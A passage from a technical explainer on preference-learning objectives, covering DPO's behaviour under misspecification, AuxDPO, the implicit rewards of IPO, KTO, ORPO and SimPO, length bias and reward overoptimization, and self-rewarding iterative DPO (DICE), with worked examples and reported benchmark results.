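Maximizing the true reward moves θ in the other direction. A small increase in θ raises the probability of A by about θ/3 and lowers that of B by the same amount. B is worth 1 more than A, so the expected reward drops by θ/3. The KL divergence from the reference model is about θ²/3, which makes the RLHF objective approximately

1 − θ/3 − βθ²/3.

This is highest at θ = −1/(2β), which is −0.05 when β is 10 (−0.053 without the approximation). DPO moved the policy about twice that far in the wrong direction.

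Other comparison counts give other results. The table shows the policy that minimizes the DPO loss for each, with β = 10.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A with C | 0.100 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| 50 of A with C, 5 of each other pair | 0.040 | 0.347, 0.320, 0.333 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
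| Equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.043 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Only A with B | −0.050 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Only B with C | −0.200 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| None (best policy for the true reward) | −0.053 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction whenever the number of A–C comparisons exceeds twice the number of A–B comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of B–C comparisons. If the data contain only B–C comparisons, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but almost four times too far, and the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

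Reward accuracy would not reveal the problem. With 50 A–C comparisons and 5 of each of the other two pairs, the implicit reward that DPO learns agrees with the majority of raters on 50 of the 60 comparisons. The implicit reward of the best policy agrees with the majority on only 10, because it ranks C above A. A developer who chose between the two policies by reward accuracy on similar data would pick the worse one.

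### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response during training. The policy and the offsets together can then fit rewards that the policy alone can't express. Without a restriction, the offsets could fit all the preferences and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so they have to satisfy

average of δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y | x) = 0,

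where the average runs over prompts and the reference model's responses, and the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Offsets that meet this condition would not move the policy if one added them to the reward in RLHF, at least while the policy stays close to the reference model.

In the example, the condition allows an offset c that is the same for A and B, because the gain from making A more likely would cancel the loss from making B less likely. C needs no offset of its own, as only differences count. Fitting the true rewards then requires

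βθ + c = 1 and −βθ + c = 2,

so c is 1.5 and βθ is −0.5. This is the approximate RLHF optimum from above. It no longer depends on the comparison counts, provided that every pair appears in the data.

When Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with counts of 50, 5 and 5, DPO reached θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895, while AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and 1.199. IPO, Azar and colleagues' loss with finite targets, also moved the wrong way, to θ = 0.10, so finite targets don't solve this problem.

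The published values of θ fit β = 1, where the approximation behind AuxDPO is poor. The exact RLHF optimum for that β is about θ = −1.0, with an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moved the policy only half as far as it should have. AuxDPO's guarantee covers only large values of β, which keep the policy near the reference model.

### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues also compared the two methods on three language models and two benchmarks, RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, and they turned these into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained each model either on UltraFeedback or on 80% of the benchmark itself, with the rest held out for testing. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model.

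| Model | Benchmark | Trained on benchmark, DPO | Trained on benchmark, AuxDPO | Trained on UltraFeedback, DPO | Trained on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
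| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO is more accurate than DPO in all twelve comparisons, with the largest leads on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The table reports likelihood ranking accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the implicit reward itself improved. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, it answered 25.4% correctly initially, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

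If limited capacity holds DPO back, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network they trained and report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block, or only a small adapter inside it. But the results in the table come from models in which all parameters were trained, so AuxDPO's advantage doesn't disappear at full capacity.

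The offsets in those runs probably do not work as the theory describes. Each training response has one offset, and the offsets must together satisfy one equation for each trainable parameter. A large model typically has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so usually only offsets of zero satisfy all the equations. In practice, the loss only penalizes violations within each batch, and another term keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. The offsets may still help in another way, such as by absorbing some of the noise in individual labels.

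### When the explicit reward model is the limited one

RLHF can fail in the same way if the explicit reward model can't express the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out whether RLHF or DPO does better under each kind of limit, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. They score each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

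| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the ideal policy** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't express it** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

Their example of a limited policy uses the same family of policies as before, but A and B both have a true reward of 1 and C has 0. With equal numbers of all comparisons, the A–C pairs push θ up as much as the B–C pairs push it down, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference model. A policy trained using RLHF with the true reward and β = 0.1 would instead almost always produce A, or almost always B, which raises the expected reward from 0.67 to nearly 1. Online DPO doesn't close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to RLHF.

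The result reverses when the limit applies to the reward model instead of the policy. The policy can now take any form, but the explicit reward for C must lie halfway between the rewards for A and B. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO finds the ideal one.

Gopalan and colleagues object that the limited-policy example depends on a symmetric reward and shows only that DPO can leave the policy unchanged. In their own example, DPO makes the policy worse.

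When both the policy and the reward model are limited, the outcome depends on which rewards each can express. If they can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. Online DPO can sometimes do better than both because it collects comparisons of responses that the current policy generates.

For real language models, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be more limited than a reward model of the same size. Like Swamy and colleagues, they argue that only the policy has to look ahead at every token. But the two models often differ in size, as in a 2022 system they cite, where a 6-billion-parameter reward model was used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

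They tested the predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on prompts from a safety dataset. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's blocks. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last block and the linear head of the reward model. In the first comparison, however, RLHF used the same model that defined the true reward, so the result shows the benefit of having the right reward, but not whether an explicit reward model would have learned it from preference pairs.

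### A case where explicit rewards need fewer samples

With finite data, explicit reward learning can have an advantage even if both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens, a and b. The true reward is a score for the first token plus a score for the two tokens together. The model represents each piece of text with d features, but the first token's score depends on only k of them.

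An explicit reward model has to learn just those k weights. The policy has to look ahead, so what it has to learn for token a is

r(a) + β · log [ average of exp( r(a, b)/β ) over b drawn from the reference model ].

The second term mixes the reward with the reference model's predictions, and in this construction it involves many more features. The policy therefore depends on many features even though the reward depends on only a few.

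Their bounds on the squared error in the reward margins, with n preference pairs and without constants, are

- k · log d / n for an explicit reward, if the method searches for the best set of k features
- √(k · log d / n) for an explicit reward, with a method that is fast enough to use
- d / n for DPO.

With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and a million pairs, the bounds are 0.00007 for the exhaustive search, 0.008 for the fast method and 0.001 for DPO. The fast method therefore has a weaker guarantee than DPO here. Its guarantee can be stronger with fewer pairs, but the proof that DPO can't beat d/n only applies when n is at least on the order of d². So only the exhaustive search is proven to beat DPO, although the fast method may do better in practice than its guarantee suggests.

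The advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, a common width for models of about 8 billion parameters, the exhaustive search would need only 1.6 to 2.9 times fewer samples than DPO, again ignoring constant factors.

Razin and colleagues object that the result requires nonstandard reward models and an estimation method tailored to one true reward. The explicit model in the proof sums a separate linear score at every position, while a standard one applies a single linear head at the end. The policy scores each candidate token using the features of the text that includes it, instead of using a separate row of the unembedding matrix for each token as a standard language model does.

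If "yes" and "certainly" have similar features, training the changed policy to prefer "yes" makes "certainly" more likely too. The proof therefore can't explain why implicit rewards fail on paraphrases. It describes a separate disadvantage, which could add to that failure. Shi and colleagues say their theorems don't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens, though they expect the intuition to hold.

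They also trained both kinds of reward from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The explicit reward did better when data were scarce, for both general quality and safety. This agrees with the theorem, but reliance on individual tokens would lead to the same result.

### Whether large models have this problem

With 50, 5 and 5 comparisons, DPO learns the wrong order because fitting the A–C pairs forces errors on the other pairs. Even a large language model is always misspecified in the strict sense, but the DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, and a model with more parameters than training responses can usually fit all of them at once.

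The chat experiments by Razin and colleagues support this, since even the implicit reward models ranked almost all the training pairs correctly. The margins could still have been wrong, but a model too limited to express the preferences would have misranked some pairs.

The version of the example with only A–C comparisons is more relevant to large models. In that version, DPO fits its data perfectly but ranks B incorrectly, even though B doesn't appear in the data. B loses probability because it shares a parameter with A. Responses also share parameters in large models, so training on one kind of comparison can change the ranking of responses that appear in none. The change can be good or bad depending on how the network generalizes, and extra capacity doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

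Misspecification in the narrower sense is more plausible when developers train only a small adapter or a few layers on a large dataset. One could test for it by changing how often each kind of pair appears in the training data, without changing the labels, and checking whether the effect on the learned ranking weakens as more parameters are trained. Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters in their language models, but varied the comparison counts only in the three-response example.

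## The implicit rewards of IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO is one of several objectives that train a policy on preference data without an explicit reward model. Others include identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). Each also defines an implicit reward, but the definitions sometimes differ, so the same policy can rank the same responses differently depending on which definition is used.

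The pair from the first section can serve as a test case. Two of the rewards depend on length, so suppose also that the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 80.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 80 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −125 | −115 |
| Average log-probability per token | −1.25 | −1.44 |
| Log-ratio of policy to reference model | −5 | −15 |

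### IPO: a finite target for the margin

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the KL penalty effective when every recorded vote on a pair goes the same way. DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. IPO maximizes the probability itself:

average of p − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where p is the probability that a rater prefers the policy's response to one drawn from the dataset. Since p can't exceed 1, a large enough β always keeps the policy close to the reference model.

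The best policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with p in place of the reward. The implicit reward is therefore still r̂ = β log(π/π_ref), but it now estimates, up to a constant for each prompt, how often a response would beat a typical response from the dataset. This interpretation doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model.

The loss, in the form given by the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), is

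L_IPO = average of [ r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) − ½ ]².

Many papers leave β out of the reward and write the target as 1/(2β), which gives the same best policy. The ½ appears because Azar and colleagues count each comparison in both orders. The target for the margin m is 1 when the winner comes first, and the target for −m is 0 when the loser comes first. The two squared errors sum to (m − 1)² + m², which is lowest at m = ½.

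The next table compares the best margins under DPO and IPO for a prompt with only two responses and unlimited votes.

| Share of raters who prefer the response | Best DPO margin | Best IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

When the vote is unanimous and β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 150, whereas under DPO the factor has no limit. In the earlier example where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c once each, DPO gave a all the probability at every β. The IPO loss is lowest when neighbouring responses are ⅓ apart in implicit reward. With β = 1, the probabilities of a, b and c are then 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

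A finite target doesn't reflect how strong a preference is. If each pair has one label, the target is ½ whether 70% or 99% of raters would have agreed with that label. The sizes of the margins then reflect preference strength only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike and averages over their labels.

The worked pair has a margin of 1.0, twice the IPO target. Its loss is 0.25, the same as before training, and the next update would reduce the margin. The two rewards are still in the correct order.

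IPO also shares two of DPO's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues show that a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one if the reference model favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2β). That log-ratio is 20 in the worked pair, so perfect IPO training would reverse the order only if β were below 0.025. Both responses can also become less likely together, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* criticises in both IPO and DPO.

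### KTO: single responses and a reference point

Each KTO training example is a prompt with one response and a label, good or bad, so the method needs no pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before.

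The reward is the same scaled log-ratio as in DPO, and the loss on one example is

- λ_D · [ 1 − σ( r̂(x, y) − βz₀ ) ] for a good response
- λ_U · [ 1 − σ( βz₀ − r̂(x, y) ) ] for a bad response.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, and developers can change them when one label is much more common than the other. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. If training raises the log-ratios of many responses, whether they are good or bad, z₀ rises too, and the loss on good responses doesn't improve.

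Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a biased estimate that takes little compute. They match each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

Suppose that z₀ is zero for the worked pair. The KTO loss was 0.50 on both responses before training. After training, it is 0.18 on the rejected response but 0.62 on the chosen one, because the chosen response's probability has fallen. The two are ranked correctly, and z₀ doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for both. The same change lowers the DPO loss, whereas training with KTO would push the chosen response's probability back up even though that response already has the higher reward.

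This dependence on absolute levels might let a developer use KTO's reward to judge a single response without comparing it to another. KTO trains good responses to any prompt to have rewards above the reference point and bad ones below it, whereas DPO's rewards for different prompts have no common zero. Comparisons of generated text can't show whether such judgments are accurate, so this would have to be tested directly.

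KTO's reward is less informative about degree. Suppose that 70% of raters call a response good, z₀ is fixed and both weights are 1. Writing s for σ(r̂ − βz₀), the average loss is

0.7 · (1 − s) + 0.3 · s = 0.7 − 0.4s.

This is lowest when s is 1, which means an infinite reward. The same is true at 51% or 99%, so the ideal reward depends only on which label is more common.

In practice, KTO's updates fade before the reward becomes very large. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example has almost no influence on training once its reward is far above or below the reference point. The influence is proportional to s(1 − s), which is at most 0.25 and falls to 0.007 for a good response whose reward is 5 below the reference point. A DPO pair with a margin of −5 keeps 99% of its maximum weight. If the response is mislabeled, the small influence keeps the model from learning the wrong label, but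 if the response is merely difficult, the model may never learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a lower β and longer training.

### ORPO: odds instead of a log-ratio

ORPO does without a reference model and combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training. It starts from the length-normalized probability

p(y | x) = exp( log π(y | x) / |y| ),

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.287 for the chosen response in the worked pair and 0.238 for the rejected one. The implicit reward is the log-odds, log[ p/(1 − p) ], and the loss is

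L_ORPO = average of { −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ · log σ( log[ p⁺/(1 − p⁺) ] − log[ p⁻/(1 − p⁻) ] ) },

with p⁺ and p⁻ for the normalized probabilities of the two responses. The first term is the supervised loss on the chosen response, and λ sets the weight of the comparison.

*ORPO* (2024) argues that training with a ratio of plain probabilities, rather than odds, would suppress the rejected response too strongly while the model is still learning the domain. If p⁺ is 0.5, for example, a margin of 1 requires p⁻ to fall to 0.18 with a log-ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.27 with a difference in log-odds.

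For a given policy, however, ORPO's reward ranks responses in the same order as the average log-probability per token, because the odds rise whenever p rises. Using the odds changes only the spacing between rewards. Normalizing for length does affect the order. Without it, p would be around 10⁻⁵⁰, 1 − p would be practically 1, and the log-odds would equal the ordinary log-probability. The rejected response in the worked pair would then get the higher reward.

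The supervised term may be partly redundant. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that the sigmoid of the log-odds is p itself. They use this to rewrite the comparison term as

−log p⁺ − log(1 − p⁻) + log[ p⁺(1 − p⁻) + p⁻(1 − p⁺) ],

which already contains the supervised loss, −log p⁺. They therefore tried removing the separate supervised term and training with the comparison alone, after an ordinary stage of supervised fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.1%, against 14.8% for ORPO in its original form and 23.4% for DPO.

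### SimPO: average log-probability per token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability directly:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y | x),

L_SimPO = −average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − γ ).

In SimPO, β only sets the scale of the reward, because there is no reference model to tie the policy to. Average log-probabilities per token differ by tenths rather than tens, so SimPO needs a much larger β, typically 2.0 to 2.5. The target margin γ is usually between 0.5 and 1.5.

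With β = 2, the example pair has rewards of −2.5 and −2.875, a margin of 0.375. The chosen response correctly gets the higher reward, but with γ = 1 the loss is still 1.05. To reach a margin of 1, the chosen response's average token probability would have to be 1.65 times the rejected response's, up from 1.21 times.

SimPO's target margin γ resembles the ½ in IPO. However, IPO penalizes a margin above its target, while SimPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows past γ, so with one label per pair the best margin is again infinite. Because an average log-probability can't rise above zero, the margin can grow beyond a certain point only if the rejected response becomes less likely.

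Meng and colleagues chose this reward so that training and generation would use nearly the same quantity. Like Chen and colleagues, they found that a DPO model's likelihoods rank only about half of the training pairs correctly. SimPO's reward ranks a pair correctly exactly when the average log-probability does. But the match with generation is only approximate, because no known method samples from the length-normalized likelihood. A SimPO model can still give the rejected response the higher total likelihood, as in the worked pair.

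### The same pair under each definition

The last column of the table shows how the margins would change if the rejected response had 100 tokens instead of 80, with the same total log-probabilities.

| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Margin if both have 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −125 | −115 | −10 | −10 |
| DPO, IPO, KTO (β = 0.1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| ORPO | −0.912 | −1.166 | +0.254 | −0.143 |
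| SimPO (β = 2) | −2.500 | −2.875 | +0.375 | −0.200 |

All the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly at the assumed lengths, but the plain log-probability doesn't. ORPO and SimPO would rank the rejected response above the chosen one if the rejected response had more than 92 tokens. The DPO, IPO and KTO rankings wouldn't change, because these rewards compare each response's probability with its probability under the reference model.

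The table applies different reward formulas to one policy. In practice, each objective would train a different policy, so the rewards would differ because of the losses as well as the formulas. IPO and KTO share DPO's reward formula, but in this example the KTO loss would raise the probability of the chosen response, while the IPO loss would shrink the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

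### Which of these rewards have a derivation

DPO's implicit reward has a theoretical basis because the optimal policy for a KL-regularized objective satisfies the same formula. IPO's derivation is equally direct. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum, the optimal policy, if the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce. With a finite dataset, that condition fails for both IPO and DPO.

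Ethayarajh and colleagues justify KTO's reward by the same formula as DPO's. But KTO's loss comes from a model of human utility, and the policy that minimizes it isn't generally the one that reinforcement learning would reach. The calculation with a 70% majority shows the difference, since the KL-regularized objective would give the majority's preferred response a finite advantage.

ORPO scores responses by their log-odds. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that, unlike DPO's score, this one doesn't come from a reinforcement learning objective, but they include it in their comparison because it works well.

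Meng and colleagues likewise justify SimPO's reward by its similarity to generation, not by a KL-regularized objective. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that one can treat SimPO as having a uniform reference model. If the reference model gives each of V tokens the same probability, a response's log-ratio is log π(y | x) + |y| · log V. Dividing by length turns the second term into the constant log V, which cancels when two responses are compared, so SimPO's reward acts as a length-normalized log-ratio to this uniform model.

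The division by length is what prevents the usual derivation. Suppose that a policy is proportional to π_ref · exp( |y| · r/β ), so that its length-normalized log-ratio might recover r. Taking logarithms and dividing by length gives

(β/|y|) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − (β/|y|) · log Z(x).

Unlike in DPO, the term with Z(x) depends on length, so it cancels only if the two responses are equally long.

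### Measured reward accuracy

Meng and colleagues compared the reward accuracy of SimPO and DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, scoring each model with its own reward. SimPO was consistently more accurate, and they concluded that its reward generalizes better.

One possible reason is that SimPO's reward already ranks responses by the starting model's likelihood before training, whereas DPO's reward starts at zero. Under the assumptions of Razin and colleagues' theorem on unseen one-token responses, IPO's accuracy would stay at 50%, as DPO's does, while SimPO's would stay at the accuracy of the starting model's likelihoods, which could be better or worse than chance.

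Some of SimPO's advantage may also come from leaving out the reference model in both training and scoring. Swamy and colleagues trained a "local" reward this way, and it was more accurate than the DPO reward even without length normalization. RewardBench found that accuracy dropped when it scored models without the reference model, but those models had been trained with one, so the result is little evidence about models trained without it.

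These results cover only familiar data. The UltraFeedback comparison tests SimPO and DPO on new pairs from the dataset they trained on, so it doesn't show how they perform on other domains or reworded responses. This section has no comparison of IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO with explicit rewards like the one Lin and colleagues made for DPO. The closest evidence comes from Razin and colleagues, who trained an implicit reward without a reference model and found that it still did worse than the explicit reward when the wording changed. Changing the loss or averaging over tokens doesn't remove the reliance on individual tokens that they describe.

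### Win rates in controlled comparisons

Most comparisons of these objectives evaluate the policies' outputs. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings, ahead of DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO on that measure.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found much smaller differences when they gave eight objectives the same supervised starting point and the same kind of search over β and learning rates. They classified the objectives by score (log-ratio or odds) and by whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depends on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pointwise loss raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's separately.

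On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a win rate of 90% to 93% with seven of the eight objectives. The eighth, a pointwise method with odds, reached 87%. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on chat data, the pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method also scored higher than every pointwise one. The choice between log-ratio and odds made no consistent difference.

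SimPO's lead over DPO also shrank. Meng and colleagues had found a lead of 7.5 points on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 8B trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same two datasets and found a lead of 2.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

KTO wasn't among the eight methods, but APO-Zero, one of the pointwise methods, is similar. On preference pairs, its loss equals KTO's with z₀ fixed at zero and equal weights, apart from a constant. APO-Zero was in the weaker group on the larger models. This seems to conflict with Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found KTO as good as DPO or better from 1 to 30 billion parameters, though the benchmarks and tuning differ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Mistral-based model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Without the reference point, KTO scored 49.5%, so z₀ helps there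 but doesn't explain most of KTO's lead.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity. Such a loss can fall when training shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt, even if their order stays the same. A pairwise loss doesn't change when the scores shift together, which leaves more capacity for correcting pairs in the wrong order. If this is right, pointwise training should also produce less accurate rankings within a prompt, but win rates can't show whether it does.

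### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In reinforcement learning, overoptimization means a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls. Direct objectives have no separate reward model, but their implicit reward can be overoptimized in the same way. When Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's target margin γ, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Larger margins also made the chosen responses less likely on average. Selecting γ by reward accuracy would therefore have produced a worse policy.

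SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, but in experiments by Meng and colleagues, its KL divergence from that model, measured on held-out chosen responses, stayed reasonably small. They attribute this to low learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models, and they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

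With Mistral 7B as the base model, lowering β increased both the divergence from the reference model and the win rate. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, a β as high as 10 worked better. Meng and colleagues suspect that staying close to the reference model is less useful when that model is weak.

IPO's finite target should limit overoptimization, since the loss rises again once a margin exceeds the target, but the win rates don't show a clear benefit. IPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested. Gorbatovski and colleagues found it about level with DPO, and it had the best length-adjusted win rate of any method they tested on Mistral 7B. Both comparisons used each method's best settings, so they don't show whether IPO declines more slowly than DPO when training runs too long.

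### Length normalization and what replaces the length bias

SimPO depends heavily on length normalization. When Meng and colleagues removed it, the models wrote long, repetitive text, and the length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for the Mistral base model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the instruction-tuned one.

This happens because a sum of log-probabilities puts long responses at a disadvantage. When the chosen response is the longer one, as in the worked pair, training has to overcome this disadvantage by making long text more probable in general. The unnormalized model also gave negative margins to pairs whose chosen response was shorter, so it had partly learned to favor length.

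Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, close to the value before preference training. The correlation describes SimPO's reward itself, but for DPO it describes only the policy's likelihood, because DPO's reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The figures therefore don't show that DPO's reward is more biased towards length than SimPO's.

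Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the models also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, an open-ended test of factual knowledge. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

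Their explanation is that features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated, and each gives some information about quality. When a developer removes the reward for one of them, the policy can still increase its reward by exaggerating the others. A test on a fixed set of responses can miss this, because the trained policy writes different responses from those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set, including ranking accuracy, can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

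Their experiment used an explicit reward and a length penalty, so it doesn't show that SimPO has this problem. But averaging per token does create a new way to raise the reward, which is to add tokens that are more likely than the response's average. Suppose the chosen response in the worked pair gains 50 tokens of stock phrases, each with a log-probability of −0.1. Its total log-probability falls from −125 to −130, but its average rises from −1.25 to −0.87, and its SimPO reward rises from −2.5 to −1.73. Under DPO's reward, the same padding would help only if training had made the stock phrases more likely than they were under the reference model.

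Finding out whether SimPO's correction causes such a shift would require examining what the policy writes after training. Meng and colleagues did this for length and found that SimPO's responses were not much longer than those of DPO or the starting models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend also reporting changes in confidence and flattery alongside correctness, and repeating the test with at least two reference policies.

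## Training a model further on its own implicit rewards

In iterative DPO, a model can label its own responses with its implicit reward, so further rounds of training need no new human labels. Some models have improved considerably this way, even though the labels contain many errors and a model would seem to have nothing to learn from its own judgements.

### The DICE algorithm

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, call their version of this procedure DICE. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues of the ranking study.) DICE starts from a model that has already been through DPO. In each round:

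1. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Each response gets a score, which is its implicit reward minus a penalty for length.
3. The response with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one.
4. Pairs from the original preference data replace a share γ of the new pairs.
5. DPO trains the current model on this mixture, with a frozen copy of the current model as the new reference model.

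The score in step 2 is

β log [ π_current(y | x) / π_previous(y | x) ] − α|y|,

where |y| is the number of characters in the response. In round 1, the previous model is the reference model from the original DPO training. In round 2, it is the model from before round 1, so the reward measures only what round 1 changed. The original preferences then affect the new labels only indirectly, although step 4 brings some of them back into training.

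Chen and colleagues tested DICE on Zephyr-7B-beta and a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B. Both models had been trained on UltraFeedback, and the prompts and replayed pairs came from a subset of about 10,000 pairs in that dataset. Each round used 9,600 pairs.

The experiments compared DICE with two ways of continuing DPO on the original pairs, one with a fixed reference model and one with a new reference model after each round. They also compared it with having the model label its own responses by writing out a grade from 0 to 5 for each. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting models scored 12.7% (Zephyr) and 18.2% (Llama 3).

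| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, fixed reference model | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Original pairs, new reference model each round | 13.4% | 4.6% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| Own responses, graded in words | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The abstract reports an improvement of more than 8% for every base model tried, but only two were tried, and they gained 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues chose β and γ by their results on AlpacaEval 2, so these gains may be slightly inflated. The same settings still worked on Arena-Hard, where Zephyr rose from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama 3 from 22.3% to 39.1%.

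### The length correction and the original pairs

Without a length penalty, the chosen responses in Zephyr's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Training on such pairs teaches the model to write longer responses, and the next round would reinforce this tendency. Chen and colleagues therefore set the length penalty α to the value that brings the average difference closest to zero. At α = 0.023, the chosen responses were 21 characters shorter on average. Finding this value requires relabelling the responses but no extra training runs.

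They then varied the penalty and the share of original pairs, with these results for Zephyr after one round:

| Share of original pairs | α | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
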